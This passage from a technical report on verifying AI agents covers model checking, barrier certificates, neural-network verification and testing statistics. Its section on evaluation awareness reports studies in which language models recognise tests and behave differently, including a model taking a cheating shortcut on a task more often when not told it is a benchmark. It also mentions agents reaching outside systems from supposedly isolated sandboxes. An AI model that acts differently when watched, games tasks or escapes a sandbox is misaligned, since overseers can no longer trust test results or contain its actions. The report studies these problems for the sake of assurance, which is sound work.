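The fault was entirely in the software and did not depend on the spacecraft having a body, so the case is good evidence that model checking is worth using on non-embodied systems. It is weaker evidence for judging an agent by its beliefs, because the errors concerned how programs shared data, not whether the agent's choices matched its beliefs. The case also shows how narrow a model-checking result can be, since finding the mistake in the module the researchers checked did not protect the module where it appeared later.

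### Agents without readable beliefs

The main objection to the method is that many of today's agents are built on language models, which have no readable beliefs or plans. A rational agent believes that a sighting is corroborated when this follows from what it has stored. The guards of its plans use the same stored beliefs, so those beliefs determine what it does. A language model can write "the sighting is corroborated", but nothing guarantees that this sentence determines its next action. A model checker could confirm that the sentence came before every alert without showing why the agent sent any of them.

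Fisher and his co-authors raised this problem in 2013, noting that neural networks can act autonomously but that the reasons for their actions are often opaque. This was part of their case for rational agents. Fisher later told Muehlhauser, in *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, that he wanted to keep the rational agent as small as possible because larger agents take more resources to verify. In his design, separate lower-level modules produce plans, and the agent chooses among them.

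A language model could be one of those modules. It could read port documents and suggest alerts, while a small agent like the one in the table decided whether to send them. The language model's mistakes would give the agent false beliefs or poor suggestions, but the proof about the agent would still hold. The network would lose some autonomy, because it could take only actions for which its engineers had written plans.

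Another approach is to have a language model write a plan in a language that a model checker can read. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues tried this on planning problems described in ordinary English in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025). The language model turned each fact into a true-or-false variable, set the starting values, and wrote each action as a change allowed only if its preconditions held. It also wrote the goal as a formula in temporal logic. The model checker NuSMV then tested whether the plan reached the goal.

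For comparison, the researchers asked the same language models to judge the plans directly.

| Language model and method | Problems with no usable result | Share of accepted plans that were valid | Share of valid plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the model checker | 34.6% | 59.2% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 97.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5 with the model checker | 6.9% | 99.4% | 93.3% |
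| GPT-5 alone | 0% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The formal step made both models less accurate, even though the last two columns exclude problems with no usable result. GPT-5's accuracy fell mostly because the system rejected valid plans, which is safer than accepting invalid ones. The formal step also gives engineers an explicit model of the plan that they can inspect, but Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's formal models passed the check without fully reflecting the intended meaning of the original plan.

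*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and identifies translation into formal language as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, 96.1% of the planning problems GPT-4o produced were grammatically valid, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model with extra training for the task reached 34.2%. These figures cover one planning language and older models, so newer models may do better.

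A small example shows how a valid formula can have the wrong meaning. Suppose an engineer writes "alert the analyst once the sighting is corroborated", and a language model translates this as

◊alert ∧ ◊corroborated,

where ◊ means "at some point" and ∧ means "and". A plan that sends the alert first and looks for corroboration afterwards satisfies this formula if the corroboration eventually comes. The model checker would approve the plan, and the approval would be correct for the formula but useless to the engineer. The earlier requirement, □(alert → B corroborated), would rule the plan out.

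Checkable plans also have to be short. Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle between 5 and 30 actions. They rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of their survey's nine main claims, so these numbers could change a lot with further studies. Many agents also don't have a complete plan to check in advance, because they choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. For example, the alerting agent might decide which document to look up next only after reading the previous one.

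The program around the language model may be easier to check. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, which extracts a graph of the possible steps from an agent's workflow and checks the graph before the workflow is used. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a policy about human approval. The checks took less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. They work only if the engineers have fixed the possible steps in advance.

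AgentVerify, another system in the survey, places the language model inside a fixed set of states and treats the model's choices as unpredictable. This extends the idea of an unrestricted environment to the agent. In the ship-watching network, the language model could try to send an alert at any time, but the surrounding program would let the alert through only in state 4. The requirement would then hold regardless of the model's internal state, because the relevant belief would be a value set by the fusion node and stored outside the model. The engineers would still have to assume that this value was true.

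## Do proofs about physical motion have a counterpart in software?

Even a sound decision can cause harm when a system acts on it, so roboticists also prove facts about motion, such as that a robot heading for a wall will stop in time. Similarly, a program moves from one state to another, and engineers can prove that it never reaches certain states.

### Stopping before a wall

A *barrier certificate* is a function B that gives every state of a system a number. Its zero line separates the unsafe states from all the states that the system can reach, as *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) explains. B has to meet three conditions:

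1. B is zero or less wherever the system can start.
2. B is greater than zero in every unsafe state.
3. If B is zero or less, it stays zero or less as the system moves.

Suppose a robot is d metres from a wall and moving towards it at v metres per second. Its brakes slow it by at least 2 metres per second every second, so it needs at most v²/4 metres to stop. Let B be that stopping distance minus the distance available:

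B = v²/4 − d.

If the robot starts braking at least 10 metres from the wall, at 6 metres per second or less, B starts at −1 or below. Driving into the wall would make d negative and therefore B positive. For the third condition, engineers calculate how fast B changes while the robot brakes:

dB/dt = (v/2) × dv/dt − dd/dt ≤ (v/2) × (−2) + v = 0.

B never increases, so the robot never hits the wall. The proof covers every permitted starting speed and distance without simulating any of them.

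The distance to the wall wouldn't work as a certificate on its own, because a robot one metre away and approaching at 6 metres per second hasn't hit anything yet but needs nine metres to stop. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) makes the general point that a safety property is an *invariant* (true in every state the system reaches) but usually isn't *inductive* (if true now, guaranteed to be true after the next step).

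### Staying within a budget

Suppose the alerting agent may spend up to 1,000 euros a month on extra satellite images, which makes the ship-watching network a digitally acting system. Let c be the amount the seller has charged and s the total the agent has recorded. The agent orders an image at price p only if s + p is at most 1,000, and then adds p to s.

The bad state is c > 1,000. But "c is at most 1,000" isn't inductive, for the same reason that the distance to the wall wasn't enough. If the seller has charged 900 euros and the record shows 0, the limit still holds, but the next order can break it. The engineers need the stronger statement that c = s and s is at most 1,000.

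| Condition | Robot | Agent with a budget |
|---|---|---|
| True at the start | B is −1 or less | c and s are both 0 |
| Preserved by every step | Braking never increases B | An order adds p to both c and s, and only if s + p is at most 1,000 |
| Incompatible with the bad state | B is positive if the robot is in the wall | If c = s and s is at most 1,000, c can't exceed 1,000 |

Proofs about physical motion have the same logical form as proofs about software. *Closure Certificates* (2023) describes barrier certificates, combined with automatic solvers, as a way to automate the search for an inductive invariant. Researchers who study physical systems have also borrowed methods from software verification, such as k-induction, which lets a proof use several steps in a row instead of one. Software engineers therefore have little need to import this kind of proof from robotics.

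For systems that change in separate steps, as programs do, a barrier certificate is both sufficient and necessary for safety, according to *Co-Buchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2023). If the agent can't overspend, a certificate proving this exists, though it may be impossible to find.

### Two orders at once

The budget proof treats an order as a single step. In real code, the agent reads the record, places the order and then updates the record. Two copies of the agent may do this at the same time. Suppose the agent has already spent 600 euros when requests A and B each need an image costing 300 euros.

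| Step | Charged | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Request A reads the record (600) | 600 | 600 |
| Request B reads the record (600) | 600 | 600 |
| A finds that 900 is within the limit and orders | 900 | 600 |
| B finds that 900 is within the limit and orders | 1,200 | 600 |
| A writes 900 | 1,200 | 900 |
| B writes 900 | 1,200 | 900 |

The agent has overspent by 200 euros, but its record shows 100 euros left. The invariant fails at the third step, when the charge has changed but the record hasn't. These six steps can happen in 20 orders, and the agent overspends in 18 of them. Testers may still miss the fault, because one request usually finishes before the next begins.

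The engineers repair the proof by making the agent reserve money before it orders. The agent checks the limit and adds the price p to s in one critical section, which no other request can interrupt. Let r be the money reserved for orders that the seller hasn't yet charged. The new invariant is c + r = s, with s at most 1,000. Reserving adds p to both r and s, and a charge moves p from r to c, so every step preserves the invariant however many requests run at once.

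When an order is cancelled, the agent should release the money reserved for it. But if the seller's confirmation gets lost, the agent may assume that the order failed and release the money, and the seller may still charge for the image. The proof therefore depends on the environment assumption that the seller charges the quoted price and never charges for a cancelled order.

### What software gains and loses

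A proof about a robot relies on a model of its brakes. If a wet floor halves the braking force, a robot moving at 6 metres per second needs 18 metres to stop, and the proof no longer applies. The robot also measures its speed and distance with some error. The budget program isn't affected by friction, and it reads its own record exactly. Its code defines how it moves from one state to the next, so engineers can verify the program itself rather than a model of it, provided the compiler and computer work correctly. This advantage doesn't extend to outside services the program depends on, such as the seller.

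Software lacks the *continuity* of physical motion. A robot moving from one place to another has to pass through the places in between, and it can move only so far in a given time. Suppose a controller checks B every tenth of a second while the robot cruises at 6 metres per second. B can rise by at most 0.6 between checks, so it's enough to brake at the first check where B is above −0.6. The budget has no such margin, because one order for 5,000 euros takes the agent from nothing spent to far over the limit. A program that enforces the limit therefore has to check each order before it goes out.

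Continuity also lets engineers predict behaviour from tests of similar cases. If a robot stops safely from 5 and from 6 metres per second, it will probably stop safely from 5.5. But testing the budget program at 300 and 900 euros does little to predict what happens when a seller writes "1.500" for fifteen hundred, which the program reads as one and a half. The contrast isn't absolute, because robots run on software too. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* deals with hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode.

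Certificates can also be easier to find for smooth motion. If engineers look only for polynomials of a certain form, a solver can usually search for one in polynomial time, but the restriction may exclude the certificate they need.

### Verifying a neural network with five inputs

All of this assumes engineers can write down what one step does in a form they can reason about. If a neural network decides which ships are suspicious, they have its code, but it consists of thousands or millions of learned numbers.

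In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system's developers had explored using 45 small networks to replace a table of more than two gigabytes. Each network has only five inputs, all physical quantities: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

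Each network has 300 ReLU nodes. A ReLU adds up weighted numbers from the layer before and passes on the result if it's positive, or zero if it isn't. Fixing which case applies at every node turns the network into a set of linear equations and inequalities, which are easy to solve. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the requirement and splits a node into its two cases only when repeated attempts to correct that node have failed. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the nodes often settled all the others.

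| Requirement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved |
| Never rate "clear of conflict" worst when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| With a large vertical gap, after "weak left", advise only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |
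| With a large vertical gap, never advise a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |

The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable behaviour, so the requirement was wrong, not the networks. The single violation in the third row was a real fault, which simulations had also shown.

Katz and colleagues couldn't completely rule out rounding errors in their tool. They also verified only the advice, leaving open whether aircraft that follow it avoid each other. Answering that question requires a model of how aircraft move, much like the model of the braking robot.

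### The scale reached by 2026

In 2017, one of the ACAS Xu problems took 50 hours to solve. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 of these problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The table gives results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, where "violated" means that it found a counterexample.

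| Task of the network | Parameters (learned numbers) | Problems | Proved | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Malware classification | 102,000–1.5 million | 150 | 121 | 29 |
| Database and video-streaming decisions | 33,000–37 million | 194 | 194 | 0 |
| Image classification (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
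| Image classification (transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 905,000–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, yet the winner still failed on them in 77 cases. This matters for intelligence networks because language models are usually transformers too. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard, identifies self-attention, which relates the parts of a transformer's input to each other, as the hardest part to verify.

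One tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so it can't reliably catch false claims of proof. On other benchmarks, eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other programs can check.

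Verifying neural networks is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Tools for large networks are therefore usually *sound but incomplete*, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains. If such a tool works correctly, its proofs hold, but it may fail to prove some true claims.

### Small changes to text

In most of the image problems, the task is to determine whether a small change to the input can change the output. Because pixels are stored as numbers, "small" is easy to define as no pixel changing by more than a stated amount. Text has no equivalent definition that everyone accepts. Changing one letter turns "not carrying fuel" into "now carrying fuel", which reverses the meaning. "The vessel has no fuel on board" shares few words with "the ship is not carrying fuel" but means the same.

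Language models convert text into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent words or sentences, and engineers can measure the distance between two embeddings. But that distance depends on the model, and people may not agree that two sentences with nearby embeddings mean the same thing. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a complete definition of robustness for discrete inputs such as text an open problem. Testing every possible text isn't feasible either, because a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens.

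One workable definition gives each word a list of permitted substitutes. A sentence of 20 words with four substitutes each has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion. *Interval bound propagation* can cover them all in one calculation:

1. For each word, find the lowest and highest value of every number in the embeddings of the word and its substitutes.
2. Carry these ranges through the network. If a node computes 2a − b, with a between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, its result lies between 1 and 4.
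3. Compare the final ranges. If the lowest possible score for the original label is above the highest possible score for any other, no combination of substitutes can change the label.

The ranges can be too wide because the method doesn't account for how numbers depend on each other. If x is between 0 and 1, the method gives x − x a range from −1 to 1, although x − x is always 0. Some robust classifiers therefore fail the check.

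A successful check proves that one classifier gives one text the same label under every listed combination of substitutions. It doesn't prove that the label is right, and if the classifier mislabels the original, it also mislabels every version. The list can be wrong too, since "harbour" can replace "port" in "left port" but not in "turned to port". The proof doesn't cover added words, deletions or full paraphrases. It also doesn't cover any other text, because proofs about a sample don't extend to other samples, as ISO/IEC notes.

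The competition's sentence benchmark uses a different definition. Its designers generated rewordings of each sentence, some with a language model, and converted them into embeddings of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box that contains those points. A proof means that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label, but a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The point the tool finds when it reports a violation may not correspond to any sentence, so the 662 violations in the table can't be read as a count of misleading sentences.

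For a larger model, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, would keep its choice of next token under small changes to the embeddings. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. Setting the calculation's safety multiplier to 2 removed all the false certificates the researchers observed. That is good experimental evidence, but weaker than a proof that no false certificate can occur. The radius also doesn't determine which rewordings, if any, the certificate covers.

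### Barriers for language models

Some researchers have applied barrier conditions directly to language models. They first choose a safe set of states, then design a controller that keeps the system inside it. *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates* (2026) distinguishes this approach from searching for a certificate for a finished system.

*BarrierSteer* (2026) works on a language model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. It uses hidden states labelled safe or unsafe to train small neural networks as barrier functions. As the model writes, the system steers the hidden states towards the learned safe set without changing the model's parameters.

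Steering addresses the third condition, and may do so more reliably than brakes on a wet floor because software computes hidden states exactly. The weak point is the second condition, that B is positive in *every* unsafe state, because training only encourages the barrier functions to classify the labelled examples correctly. If a dangerous request is unlike those examples, the functions may rate the resulting state as safe, and the steering will leave it alone. The guarantee is therefore relative to a trained classifier, much as the earlier proofs were relative to an agent's beliefs.

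The agent with a budget doesn't have this problem, because "more than 1,000 euros" defines the bad state exactly. Nobody has an equally exact definition of dangerous text. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) proposes a related form of control. A safety margin is a distance from a boundary, so it helps only if the boundary is in the right place. Steering may still make harmful output rarer, but experiments have to show that.

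### Where proofs about learned parts make sense

ISO/IEC notes that when each input has its own meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, engineers can specify *global* properties, which hold for all possible inputs. Several parts of the ship-watching network could have such inputs.

| Learned part | Inputs | What a proof could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a detection to a broadcast | Distance, time gap, speeds, courses | It never matches two reports if the ship would have had to exceed 60 knots |
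| Suspicion score for a track | Hours of silence, distance from the coast, number of nearby ships also silent | A longer silence never lowers the score if nothing else changes |
| The satellite company's ship detector | Pixels | In one given image, slight changes in brightness don't hide the ship |
| Classifier for port documents | Text | In one given document, listed substitutions don't change the label |

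The first two rows list global properties, and the last two list properties local to one sample. The second row has a precedent in the competition's database and streaming problems, some of which require a network to give a larger output for a larger input. The winning tool proved every problem in that group.

Engineers don't always need to verify the neural network. For the first row, an ordinary line of code could reject any match that implies more than 60 knots, whatever score the network gives it. If the network handles port documents as CaMeL does, engineers could verify the program that compares the dates but not the language model that extracts them. Neural-network verification is more useful for the suspicion score, because a requirement about how the score responds to longer silence compares two inputs, so checking one output at a time can't enforce it.

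## Which ways of testing robots carry over to software?

Proofs cover only some of the requirements on the ship-watching network. Its engineers test the rest, and most methods for testing autonomous systems come from robotics. Software tests are quick and cheap, and a failed test damages no equipment, so one might expect these methods to work even better on systems without a body.

### What changes without a body

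In 2014, robotics researchers listed 26 open problems in verification. Redfield repeats the list in *Assuring Autonomy for Defense Systems*, adds two problems about deep learning, and remarks that new problems are appearing faster than solutions. The table lists ten of the 28 problems and gives this report's judgment, not Redfield's, of what happens to each when the system is the ship-watching network.

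| Open problem for robots | Without a body | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the machine's physical structure suits its task | Vanishes | There is no structure |
| Recreate in the physical world a failure found in simulation | Nearly vanishes | Engineers can restore a saved state and replay the inputs |
| Feed results from physical tests back into formal models | Shrinks | Engineers can often analyse the program itself |
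| State requirements without designing the solution | Stays | It concerns what people want |
| Capture goals that nobody wrote down | Stays | It concerns what people want |
| Decide when there is enough evidence | Stays | More tests don't settle what counts as enough |
| Generalise from a limited number of tests | Grows | One changed letter can reverse a meaning |
| Combine performance, safety and security | Grows | An adversary only has to send the system data |
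| Model a system whose workings are hidden | Grows | Language models often run on a supplier's computers |
| Show that a patch adds no faults without repeating the whole verification | Grows | Suppliers can change their software overnight |

Engineers can replay a failure only in programs they control, because a language model on a supplier's computers may answer the same question differently the next day. Software changes more often than a robot does, but its engineers can rerun every test each night, which makes frequent patches less of a problem.

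### When the system writes its own commands

Spacecraft engineers have traditionally controlled a craft with a *sequence*, a time-ordered list of commands. They test each command separately, then run the whole sequence on the ground before sending it to the craft. A sequence has only one or a few possible paths, so these tests cover nearly everything the craft will do, including unexpected interactions between commands.

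An autonomous system chooses its commands in response to what it encounters, so engineers cannot know in advance which sequence to test. They can test each command separately, but this misses interactions between commands.

This argument also applies to systems without a body. Suppose the alerting agent has six tools and investigates a ship in ten steps, using one tool at each step. There are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible sequences. A thousand copies of the agent, each running one sequence a minute, would take 42 days to test them all. With twenty steps, they would take almost seven million years, even if each tool always returned the same output.

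Engineers can still use part of the method for testing robots if a software agent writes its whole plan before it starts, as in CaMeL. They can run the plan in a copy of the network and inspect the result before running it on the real network. This isn't possible for agents that choose one step at a time.

### What a sandbox can copy

Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, argue that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to assess an autonomous system as a whole. In their set-up, a simulator runs the system and its surroundings, a scenario generator steers it into situations worth testing, and a monitor checks each run against the specification.

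They reject the common argument that a low enough risk per simulated mile nearly guarantees that a driverless car is safe. Some simulated miles are more informative than others, and someone has to show how simulated miles relate to real ones.

A robot's simulator has to imitate the machine too, including its brakes and cameras. The network's engineers can instead use a *sandbox*, a closed-off copy of the network's computers and data, to run the same programs that will go into use and give them last month's reports exactly as they arrived.

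Everything around those programs is still an imitation. If the new version looks up a document that the old one never requested, the recording contains no reply, so someone has to invent one. The port owns its booking system, so the engineers write a stand-in from the manual, which may not mention that the real system drops requests at midnight. The analyst in the sandbox is a script or a volunteer with nothing at stake, and the simulated smugglers behave as the engineers expect smugglers to behave. Connecting the sandbox to the real booking system would remove the need for a stand-in, but a test could then hold a real ship. AI agents have already reached outside systems from tests that companies believed were isolated.

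Sifakis and Harel want a simulation to be realistic, to have well-defined states that a monitor can check, and to work at different levels of detail. For vehicles, realism and well-defined states are hard to combine because developers often build simulators on game platforms that weren't designed to provide checkable states. The network's states are already data, so its monitor can read the trace. Realism is harder to achieve. Instead of lifelike images, the sandbox needs believable ship names, plausible delays, and the error messages that a real port registry would send.

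### How many tests are enough

A car maker might want to show that its cars have fewer than one accident per million hours. Leahy and colleagues point out that collecting enough evidence on the road would mean using unverified cars for a long time.

Suppose each test fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on p with 95% confidence, engineers find the value at which n passes in a row would have only a 5% chance:

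(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Showing that a system fails no more than once in a million tests therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. A robot that completes one test an hour, day and night, would need about 340 years to run them, while a thousand copies of a program, each running one-minute tests, would need 50 hours.

That comparison slightly favors software, because the 50 hours of testing give a limit per one-minute run. If the requirement is per hour of operation, as it is for the cars, the copies have to run for a total of three million hours, which takes 125 days unless they can process recorded data faster than it originally arrived.

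A single failure in n tests raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of failure from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the engineers then fix the fault, they have a different program and, strictly, should start counting again, which is practical with software.

The same arithmetic makes the deadlock on Deep Space 1 less surprising. Even if the team's roughly 3,000 test runs on Earth were independent, they supported only the claim that the program would deadlock in fewer than about one run in a thousand under test conditions.

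### Similar tests and adversaries

The 3/n limit assumes that the tests are independent and drawn from the same mix of situations as real use. Both assumptions can fail badly in software.

Tests that take little effort to generate are often near-copies of each other. Suppose the engineers generate their three million tests from 3,000 templates, making a thousand variants of each that differ only in the ship's name and the date. If all the variants of a template pass or fail together, the engineers have in effect run only 3,000 tests, and the limit on the failure rate is one in a thousand instead of one in a million.

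The mix of situations is a harder problem. Leahy and colleagues write that, for systems with opaque AI components, any assumptions about the distribution of data "will very likely be wrong", and smugglers have a reason to make such assumptions wrong. Suppose the network fails on one ordinary voyage in ten million because of an odd combination of characters in the ship's name. Three million random tests have a 74% chance of missing this fault. A smuggler who discovers the combination will use it every time. If smugglers make 1% of all voyages and share the combination, the network fails on 1% of voyages, which is 100,000 times the rate in ordinary traffic.

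People can attack robots too, but bad weather isn't aimed at a robot's weak points. Fast, easy testing also helps the attacker. A smuggler who gets hold of the program, or a similar one, can try a thousand names a minute.

Random tests on recorded traffic can therefore support a claim about accidental failures in similar traffic. The engineers have to attack the network themselves to find failures that smugglers could cause deliberately. If they find none, they still haven't measured a failure rate, because nobody knows how their ideas for attacks compare with the smugglers'.

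### An operating domain without roads

Engineers also have to state the operating domain their tests cover. The car industry defines this as the *operational design domain*, and Leahy and colleagues want a more general definition for other autonomous systems.

The ship-watching network's operating domain could consist of sources, languages, tools and permissions. The table lists three values to test for each of ten conditions, in a version of the network that can order images and, if authorised, place holds on ships.

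| Part of the domain | Condition | Values to test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Delay of transponder reports | Under 5, 5–10, 10–20 minutes |
| Sources | Delay of satellite detections | Under 10, 10–20, 20–30 minutes |
| Sources | Ships per day | Under 200, 200–600, 600–1,000 |
| Languages | Language of port documents | English, French, Spanish |
| Languages | Form of port documents | Form fields, free text, scanned page |
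| Tools | Port registry | Answers at once, answers after a retry, doesn't answer |
| Tools | Satellite-image orders | Delivered on time, delivered late, cancelled |
| Tools | Weather forecasts | Current, a day old, missing |
| Permissions | Money left for images | 1,000 euros, 300 euros, none |
| Permissions | Holds on ships | Never, if the analyst authorises one, unless she objects |

A document in Greek or a transponder delay of forty minutes is outside this domain, so the test results don't apply to it. The driving definition's examples describe a car's surroundings, and none closely matches permissions. The network's engineers need to include permissions because one extra tool changes what the network can do, even if nothing at sea has changed.

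The network can check many of these conditions itself, for example by reading timestamps or its record of spending. Leahy and colleagues distinguish a system that has left its domain from one whose model of the domain is wrong. If a language detector labels a Portuguese document as Spanish, the network has left its domain, but its records wrongly show that it is still inside. The table also doesn't cover whether smugglers still behave as they did when the engineers ran the tests, and the network can't determine this from timestamps.

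Leahy and colleagues want the system itself to assess how much a change has weakened its verification, and to warn its users. For instance, when a supplier replaces the language model, the network could mark its alerts as coming from an untested version.

### Combinations of conditions

For ordinary software, engineers can measure how much of the code their tests run. Sifakis and Harel see no clear equivalent for autonomous systems, partly because nobody has a complete list of requirements and scenarios. *Challenges of Assured Autonomy* (Kuhn, 2024) lists combinatorial methods among recent approaches to the problem. Engineers use these methods to measure coverage of the input space by counting how many combinations of conditions their tests include.

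Ten conditions with three values each have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. But some faults need only two conditions to coincide, such as a scanned document and a registry that answers after a retry. *Pairwise testing* requires every pair of values, for any two conditions, to occur together in at least one test. Two conditions alone have nine pairs, so no pairwise set can have fewer than nine tests. Fifteen are enough for all ten conditions, and engineers can construct them by hand:

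1. Number each condition's values 0, 1 and 2, and divide the conditions into four groups, A to D, with at most three in each.
2. Write nine tests in which all the conditions in a group have the same number. Give A the number a and B the number b, using all nine choices of a and b. Give C the remainder of a + b after division by 3, and D the remainder of a + 2b. Any two conditions from different groups now meet in all nine ways.
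3. Conditions in the same group have so far met only with equal numbers. Add six tests in which the first, second and third members of every group take the numbers 0, 1 and 2 in each of the six possible orders. This supplies the unequal pairs.

At one test an hour, a robot would finish these fifteen tests within a day but would need nearly seven years to test all 59,049 combinations. The thousand copies of the network could test every combination in an hour, so its engineers don't need pairwise testing. With twenty conditions, however, even the thousand copies would need more than six years, so pairwise testing becomes useful again.

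The fifteen tests can include at most 1,800 of the 3,240 three-way combinations, so they may miss a fault that needs three conditions at once. Testing every combination in the table would still leave gaps. "Free text in English" is one value in the table but covers an endless number of documents. The table also leaves out timing, such as a corroboration withdrawn while the agent is fetching a document.

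### Models that recognise a test

A language model may be able to detect from the text of a test that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. It could then behave differently during the test, whereas a robot's brakes work the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. This problem affects the parts of the network that use language models but not, for example, the fusion node's calculation of a ship's position.

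*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about whether a record came from a test. The share of answers pointing to a test gave each record a score. From these scores they calculated the AUROC, the chance that a random test record scores higher than a random record of real use, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from showing almost no such awareness to coming close to American ones within a few months.

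These figures show what models can do when asked, but not whether they think about tests unprompted or act differently because of them. The measurement also picks up other differences between the records. For instance, 11.25% of the variation in scores for records of real use depended on which model had written them.

Models' written reasoning gives mixed evidence about whether they recognise tests. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models showed awareness of a test in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very low rates, but says it is likely that models sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it.

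According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, the company's programming tool. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0–83.7% of the test runs, but in only 4.6–23.5% of the cases from real use.

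All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although a model might be expected to behave better when it notices a test. The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain this. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of runs, compared with 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in data, perhaps because a warning then looked like part of an attack. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately, and that six models are few. The test still had some value, since OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores also tended to do better in real use.

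A smaller experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), found a change in the other direction. It used a task that tempts agents to cheat and, in some runs, added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, did so in 57% and 53%. These results come from a single task, and the author calls them very tentative.

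Since the error can go either way, engineers can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin to a test result. It also undermines the limit of 3/n. Suppose a model passes all three million tests but recognises 80% of them as tests. Only the other 600,000 provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the limit rises from one failure in a million to five in a million. Engineers can calculate this new limit only if they know which tests the model recognised. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has acknowledged its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

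More realistic tests should help, though a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Models can recognise even a replay of real conversations as a test if a tool's simulated replies are inconsistent. OpenAI has also built tests from incidents in real use and reports that improving models' results on them led to safer behaviour in production, though this is the company's assessment of its own models.

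A simpler precaution for an advisory system is to connect a new version of the network to the live feeds and withhold its alerts from the analyst. The network then processes real data, so there is no staged scenario for it to detect. This doesn't test how the analyst or the smugglers would react. It also works less well for a digitally acting system, because somebody has to invent the replies to its orders.

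### What developers reported

There is little evidence about how thoroughly developers test autonomous systems in practice. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey with 110 qualifying respondents, but they responded between April and June 2019. The largest group, 40% of those who named their industry, worked on space systems. Most of the questions about verification had only 32 to 37 respondents each.

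Of the 32 who answered whether they had specifically verified and validated the autonomous functions, 18 (56%) said yes. If this were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 72%, but the researchers recruited people through contacts, mailing lists and conferences, so the real uncertainty is larger. The most common method was testing in simulation, and the least common was automated analysis of models, the category closest to model checking.

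The survey is weak evidence about agents built on language models, because only 12% of the autonomous components used machine learning of any kind. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating it to find out what has changed. Of the 36 original respondents, 83% had checked performance and 56% had checked safety, but only four (11%) had checked security, which would be worrying if it still held for software-only systems.

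## Can a runtime monitor keep a software system within its limits?

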